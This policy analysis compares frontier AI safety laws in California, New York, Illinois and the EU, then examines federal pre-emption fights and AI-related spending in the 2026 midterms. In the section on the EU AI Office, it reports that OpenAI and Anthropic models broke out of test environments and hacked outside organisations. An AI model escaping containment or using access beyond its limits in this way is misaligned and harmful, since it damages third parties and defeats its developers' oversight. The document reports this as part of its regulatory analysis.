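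SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53, but the attorney general could have sought them only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. If one reckless release in a hundred caused harm or posed such a threat, the average fine per reckless release would have been at most $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum. SB 1047's main advantage was that the attorney general could also have sought damages and asked a judge to stop the company.

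These sums leave out damage to a company's reputation, lost customers and lost investor confidence. For a famous company, bad publicity from a lawsuit by California's attorney general could easily cost more than $1 million. That makes the law more effective than the table suggests, though a company competing closely with its rivals might still take the risk.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53's main provisions were final. The act was closer to SB 1047. Its original version would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento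 Effect". New York legislators also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois brought back audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law closely follows the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but it is the first in the country to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. All three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table, based on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), shows where the laws differ.

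| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

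The Illinois audit is more demanding than the one in the White House accord of September 2026. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but it cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

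In the deterrence sum, an audit raises p, because a company that skips its tests is more likely to be found out. But the higher penalty of $3 million is still smaller than a gain of $9.6 million, so deterrence still depends heavily on how much a damning public report would hurt the company. The auditor judges only whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

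Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins point out that ordinary auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. METR and Apollo Research have relevant experience, but they would have to show that their arrangements with developers met the law's conditions.

Industry groups lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. OpenAI had opposed similar bills. It endorsed this one as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a national standard, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business, and it would be awkward to run a separate safety programme for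 the rest of the country.

### Can Washington override the states?

Some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pre-empt state AI laws. In 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws in its budget bill (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*), but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By April 2026, two attempts in Congress had failed, according to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026).

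President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute up to late November.

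Butler is right about the executive order. It can direct government lawyers to sue, but a judge still has to decide whether federal law displaces a state's. But threats might get states to change their laws without a judgment. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since Colorado had amended the law before.

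Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It runs to 269 pages, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). If Congress passed it, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

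If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the three-year ban would last until early 2030. New York's law would have been in force for only a few months when the ban began, and Illinois could not require its first audits in 2028.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026, and that it could also conflict with stricter bills that California legislators had just proposed. Obernolte and Trahan also have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws, so the bill's narrower scope does little to reassure their supporters.

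The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws less likely. In November Trahan called for *floor pre-emption*, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stronger rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the new Congress could bring a federal standard without ending the variety of state laws. For now, no federal statute overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law.

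### One national rule or several state ones?

The best argument for a national rule is that companies train a frontier model once and then sell it everywhere. If Illinois requires an audit, users in Texas also get an audited model and pay for it, though they had no say in the requirement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make the constitutional argument that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI companies, but that does not determine whether their argument is sound.

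Advocates of a national rule also worry about cost and competition. Adam Thierer, testifying at the hearing “AI at a Crossroads”, told Congress that states were importing European-style regulation and urged it to act quickly. An essay in Lawfare warns that early mistakes could be hard to undo, because rules tend to protect the big companies that can best afford to comply.

These arguments are stronger against some other state laws than against the three on frontier AI. The three spare small companies most of the burden, and they are so similar that Latham & Watkins expects developers to need "only modest adjustments" to comply with Illinois's version before the audits begin. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar provisions in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A patchwork could still develop if California passes its stricter proposals and other states don't. California evidently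 values uniformity too, since SB 53 prevents its cities and counties from making rules on the same subject.

Supporters of state laws can point out that the choice so far has been between state rules and none. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). States can also test rules that Congress might later copy. Singer and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. If the Illinois audits turn out to be useless or very expensive, Congress could find that out before requiring them nationally.

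The state laws have a flaw as experiments, though. If developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, the companies audited under Illinois law will be the same ones operating in California, so there will be no unaudited group to compare them with. Legislators will be able to learn what an audit costs and what it finds, but not easily whether it makes models safer.

A federal floor would preserve the Illinois audits and still give people in the other 47 states some protection. SB 53 already allows something similar, since the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. But it can be hard to decide which of two rules is stricter. One state might require reports within 72 hours but count only incidents in which somebody dies, while the federal rule allows 15 days but also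 counts stolen model weights. Somebody would have to decide whether the state's rule still applies, and a developer that disagreed with the decision would probably go to court.

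## How did the European Union make safety duties enforceable?

The European Union already has a single law on frontier models for its whole market, the AI Act, while the US Congress has not managed to pass one. The Act places duties on any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to meet these duties. By early December it had asked many questions but had not issued any fines.

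### How did general-purpose models get into the Act?

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A model that can write a poem, an employment contract or a computer virus doesn't fit this scheme, because its developer cannot know what customers will do with it.

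In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, urged lawmakers to close this gap. The EU's national governments were working on it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in December 2022 they agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the companies that develop such models.

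Large American developers mostly wanted the duties to fall on businesses that used models for risky purposes. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to a document that Time magazine obtained.

More dangerous opposition came from governments late in the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the duties. Parliament's negotiators refused. The deal of December 8, 2023 kept the duties legally binding but let companies show that they complied by following a code of practice.

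Safety advocates can fairly claim to have noticed the gap early, but it is harder to credit them with closing it, because ChatGPT would probably have forced legislators to address general-purpose models anyway.

### What does the Act require?

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

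The Act has stricter rules for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these harms, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

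Developers of these models must tell the Commission about them. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

Much of this was in the White House commitments of 2023. The Act's duty to reduce risk goes beyond SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework, and is closer to the "reasonable care" that California's vetoed bill would have required. But legislators left it to the Code of Practice to specify how much risk is too much, which tests a company should run and how secure its computers must be.

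### Who wrote the Code of Practice?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, campaign groups and businesses that build on other companies' models. The process began in September 2024 and produced three public drafts, each followed by a round of written comments. The chairs also held workshops with the companies that would have to follow the Code.

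Companies wanted a shorter, looser text. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls many of the draft commitments on systemic risk "overly prescriptive". It also asks for two measures to be deleted, saying they would make developers prove their own compliance. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected in March 2025 that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

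The drafters missed their May 2 deadline, and the Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

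### What do signatories have to do?

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, as ISMS.online, a compliance software company, explains. A signatory with a new frontier model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Whenever it changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must look for others.
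3. It analyses each risk with evaluations and threat models. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. It adds safeguards against misuse and theft.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable.
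7. It keeps watching the model after release and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days.

The required record of changes addresses one of SaferAI's complaints about company frameworks. But the company still sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. An official who thinks the threshold is wrong has to argue that the company has failed in its general duty to reduce risk.

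The public also sees less of this paperwork than it does in California. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, while the Code requires only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European system therefore relies more on officials and less on outside critics than California's does.

### What difference does signing make?

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either.

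A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has the same duties as signatories such as Google, but it has to show in some other way that it fulfils them and can expect more questions. A signatory can point to the Code, which saves effort for both the company and the Commission, though Deloitte notes that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

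Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that leaves it must still satisfy Article 55, whereas one that abandoned the White House commitments had no remaining obligation.

### Did the Code copy a company's promise?

One requirement in the Code can be traced most of the way back to a company's promise. Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023, and the Seoul signatories made a similar promise in May 2024 to hold back models that were too risky. In July 2025, the Code's signatories agreed to proceed with a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Act requires companies only to assess and reduce risks, so the Code's drafters must have found the idea of a stopping rule elsewhere, and the Seoul text is the closest match.

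The Code's resemblance to the earlier Seoul promise does not prove that its drafters drew on it. Governments helped to shape that promise, and stopping rules are much older than AI. Nuclear reactor operators have them, for example. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. This comparison can show that a precedent existed, but not that the drafters used it. Proving that would take drafting notes or an account from one of the chairs.

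In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. But it had signed the Code, so it still has to judge a model's risks acceptable before going ahead and explain that judgement to the AI Office. This duty is weaker than the original promise because Anthropic applies criteria it wrote itself, though it is harder to abandon because Anthropic cannot edit the Code.

### What did the Digital Omnibus postpone?

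In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act. The version that took effect in July 2026 did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
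| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The package set new dates for high-risk systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It also banned, from December 2, 2026, AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The short delay for marking content applies only to companies that supply AI systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that businesses that use AI to make deepfakes had to start labelling them in August.

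High-risk uses include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a welfare payment or entry at a border. These are close to the problems that civil-society groups at Bletchley wanted governments to tackle first, but Europe has ended up enforcing its rules on catastrophic risk more than a year before most of its rules on these everyday harms. People who lose a job or a benefit because of a faulty system still have to wait for enforcement. The gap need not mean officials cared less about them, because the Code was already finished, whereas the proposed delay depended on whether technical standards for high-risk systems were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

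### What has the AI Office done with its powers?

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meaning private discussions with a company about its practices. If these don't settle the matter, it can use formal powers.

| Power | Article of the Act | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Several rounds of requests |
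| Test a model, with compulsory access to it | 92 | None announced |
| Require a company to reduce a risk | 93 | None announced |
| Restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled | 93 | None announced |
| Fine the company | 101 | None |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In the earlier example, such a company gains $9.6 million by skipping a week of tests, so even a 1% chance of paying the maximum would be enough to deter it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a first offender would probably pay much less. A forced withdrawal from the European market might deter a company more.

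The Commission cannot fine a company quickly. Under an implementing regulation that has applied since August 10, 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), it first opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it access to the file and considers its written reply.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company can ignore one such request without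 paying a fine, but not a second.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more specific questions, because models from both companies had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. Each then received two formal requests and answered both, the second by November 24. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission refused to publish the number of incidents.

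The next step may be a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since both sets of incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption is clear. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police testing itself, but could act once a model had escaped and affected the European market. The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a hack does the same harm whether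 or not the model is still in development, but it is much less certain that a court would accept it. California's law is weaker in most respects, but it explicitly requires large developers to address risks from models they use internally.

The office also has to check what companies tell it. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. At the end of July, the EU gave the office an enforcement team of 38. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, for example about computing power and test results. The letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the EU to build the capacity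 to verify such claims.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and held a special meeting on loss of control in October. People who work with AI developers can also report suspected violations to the office through a confidential channel. The channel is open to more people than SB 53's whistleblower protections cover, but it does not in itself protect them from being sacked.

### Is it better to pass the general law first?

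The EU began with a general duty to reduce risk and asked experts to work out what it meant, whereas California made compulsory the documents that companies already wrote. A company that weakens its framework can then comply with the weaker version in California, but in Europe it would still have to convince the AI Office that its precautions were adequate.

The European method also let legislators correct an omission in the 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. They added these rules partway through the process and left the technical detail to a code of practice, so that the tests used in 2023 would not be written into a statute that is hard to amend.

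The EU process was slow, though, with more than five years between the Commission's proposal and the first day it could fine a developer of general-purpose models. By comparison, the safety duties in California's SB 53 took effect six months after Senator Wiener added them to the bill, and less than two years after he introduced SB 1047. A general duty also leaves companies unsure what they must do until somebody fills in the detail, and companies had the final text of that detail only about three weeks before the EU duties began to apply.

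The two routes are also more similar than they seem. When the experts defined adequate precautions, the main existing examples were the frameworks that companies had written for themselves. Stelling and colleagues point out that signatories must submit a framework that meets specified criteria, so the EU adopted the companies' format but added requirements for its content. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argued soon after the Code was published that its success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. The Act's general duty also depends on how strictly the AI Office is willing to apply it.

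### Did companies write their own rules?

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had privileged access to the drafting. Companies could question the chairs directly in workshops of their own, while most other participants attended large online meetings and sent in comments. The companies also had staff to read every draft closely, which a small charity may not have.

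The defence is that only the companies had the necessary knowledge. Only a handful have trained a frontier model, protected its weights from spies or tried to test it thoroughly in the weeks before a release. Experts who ignored these companies might have demanded tests that don't work, or deadlines no laboratory could meet.

This is a good reason to question companies at length about what is feasible, especially on security, where they publish so little. It is a much weaker reason to give them special influence over how much risk the public should accept, because developers have no particular expertise in that question and an obvious interest in the answer. Outsiders also had some of the relevant knowledge. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute had all tested frontier models by then, and the chairs included leading AI researchers.

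Meta did not sign, so the companies clearly didn't get everything they wanted. But outsiders can't tell from the drafts alone why a measure became weaker from one version to the next. The chairs may have found it unworkable, or a company may just have disliked it. A published record of who asked for each change would let outsiders tell which.

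## How do campaigners, voters and industry money shape the rules?

AI developers could question the drafters of Europe's Code of Practice in dedicated workshops. Most people who want stricter rules don't have that access, so they put pressure on companies and politicians in other ways. The table gives one example of each.

| Method | How it is supposed to work | Case | Result | Evidence that the campaign caused it |
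|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting bills | A busy legislator gets a finished text | Encode and two other groups sponsored California's SB 53 | It became law in 2025 | Good for their involvement, weak for any single clause |
| Briefing legislators | Officials learn about a gap in a bill | The Future of Life Institute urged EU lawmakers in 2021 to cover general-purpose models | The AI Act covers them | Weak, since ChatGPT would probably have had the same effect |
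| Monitoring companies | Bad publicity makes it costly to break a promise | Critics, including researchers at rival companies, complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card | xAI published one the next month | Moderate, since the card came soon after the complaints |
| Protest | A company or government cannot ignore the attention | Activists went on hunger strike against AI companies in 2025 | The companies carried on | None |
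| Advertising | Voters hear something bad about a candidate | The Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina | Buckhout lost | Weak, since Democrats did well almost everywhere |
| Election spending | Politicians fear becoming the next target | Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores in New York | Bores lost | Weak, since Bores's supporters spent more |

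Campaigners' influence is best documented in bill drafting, because California records each bill's sponsors. Those records list Encode, a youth advocacy group, as a sponsor of SB 53. But others also influenced the text, so the sponsors can't claim credit for everything in it.

Protest is much harder to assess. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Michael Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, which he hoped would be harder to ignore than a one-day demonstration. Others fasted in the San Francisco Bay Area and India. The strikes attracted press coverage, but no company stopped developing frontier models.

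A protest can also work indirectly. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads, annoyed the public and declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, still credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate organisations won policy changes. If the AI hunger strikes had a similar effect, other people would achieve the results later, and those results would be very hard to trace back to Trazzi.

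### What do people say they want?

Polls generally find that people are worried about AI and want more regulation. The polls' estimates of how much this affects voting vary widely, mostly because the questions differ.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | 3,513 UK residents | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% said laws and regulation |
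| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | How big is the risk that AI "will destroy humanity"? | 63% said at least moderate |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | US voters | What is the most important issue in deciding your vote? (open answer) | Less than 0.5% said AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | US voters | What is "the most important problem facing the US today"? | 3% said AI |
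| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | People who had voted | How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote? | 56% said crucial or major |

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the Politico result and adds that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought destruction almost certain. Taking this literally would be rash, since people who really expected AI to kill everyone would presumably mention it when asked about the country's biggest problem.

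The last three rows of the table are easier to reconcile, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of things a major factor. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that even more voters in the same poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, would benefit from a more dramatic reading, so the newsletter's caution is reassuring. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a developer tests its models for hacking ability.

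### Why can a popular rule carry little weight?

A politician can ignore a majority if nobody in it will vote differently as a result. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 70% of them want strict AI laws, but only 1% of all voters choose a candidate on that basis. A member of Congress who sides with the industry risks losing at most 3,000 votes. Industry-funded advertising might easily win the member more votes than that.

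But 3,000 votes can decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political groups that favours AI safety rules, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares AI safety with gun safety and abortion. Neither has ever been a top-five issue for most voters, but the minority who care most can be large enough to swing elections.

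Hashim and colleagues also point out that, although few voters in the battleground states put AI first, more chose it than chose crime, gun policy or racism. By that standard AI is now a normal second-tier political issue, whereas in the previous election it affected almost nobody's vote.

Some evidence suggests that people will vote on AI when it is directly on the ballot. In November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The results show widespread opposition to data centres, at least in places that held a vote. They provide very little evidence about support for audits or safety frameworks, which were not on the ballot.

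### Who paid for the 2026 contest?

Most of the money came through *super PACs*, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In March 2024 Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, told VentureBeat about plans to raise millions of dollars for what Beall believed was the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. The sums soon grew much larger.

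Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. Several groups then formed to oppose it.

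| Group | Aim | Money | General election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides the states | About $100 million at launch, of which it spent roughly $28 million by mid-October | Won many safe seats but lost its biggest competitive race |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one primary alone | Mixed |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | About $5 million at launch | All five candidates it opposed lost |
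| Tomorrow Together | Regulation of AI and data centres | $4 million | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later cancelled a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Public First has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. That condition restricts less than it seems to, because the gift can free up other donors' money for elections.

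The Guardrails Alliance got its money from tech workers, trade unions and parents. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance*. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group campaigned against candidates from both parties.

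Super PACs that wanted stronger AI rules ended up outspending those on the industry side, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). That makes a total of $72.3 million, while a tracker run by the writer Molly White put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Either total is only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts in outside spending on House and Senate races, so AI groups could hope to affect particular races but not the national result.

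Some of the money is also hard to trace, and voters can't easily judge a campaign's motives if they don't know who it paid. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The biggest election fight over AI in 2026 was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

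Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and he lost. But AI money spent in support of him was almost twice the amount spent against him, so it is far from clear that money decided the race. The group also gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The better argument for attacking Bores is that it would deter other legislators. A state legislator who reads about the campaign may decide to write a bill on a safer subject. This effect is very difficult to measure because bills that were never written usually leave no record. There is some evidence against a strong effect, as Illinois's governor signed the country's strictest frontier AI law about two weeks after Bores lost. Bores also told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of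 AI", though a losing candidate has an obvious reason to describe it positively.

After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge analysed federal election filings in late October and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### What did the money buy in November?

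Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, by Stan's count. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists several other results. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 to stop her winning the seat, and she lost. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, who also lost. Public First also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd district, but he lost in November.

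Win rates are a poor measure of a group's influence on elections, because any group can achieve a high one by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake's claim to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. The group had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

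The safety groups' perfect records deserve the same suspicion. Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans in close races in one of the best years for Democrats in half a century. Suppose each of its six targets had an 80% chance of losing without the group's attacks. If the results were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of all six losing. A national swing moves close races together, so the chance was probably higher. The record alone therefore doesn't show whether the advertising had any effect.

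A better test would compare the swing in those districts with the swing in similar districts without the adverts. Even this would be imperfect, because groups choose races where they expect to do well.

### Did AI decide the election?

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that AI mattered a lot in the election. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid adverts about AI or holding the industry to account, and estimated that the adverts cost $60 million. It found only two Democratic adverts from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, Tech Oversight infers that all the candidates who ran the recent adverts had found the message effective.

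This is decent evidence that professionals thought the message would help, but not that it changed who won, because a message can do well in testing and still change very few votes. The most common theme was that Republicans had done favours for rich technology companies while ordinary people paid more for everything. A candidate could make that argument without any view on dangerous AI. Exceptions included an advert in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned about human extinction.

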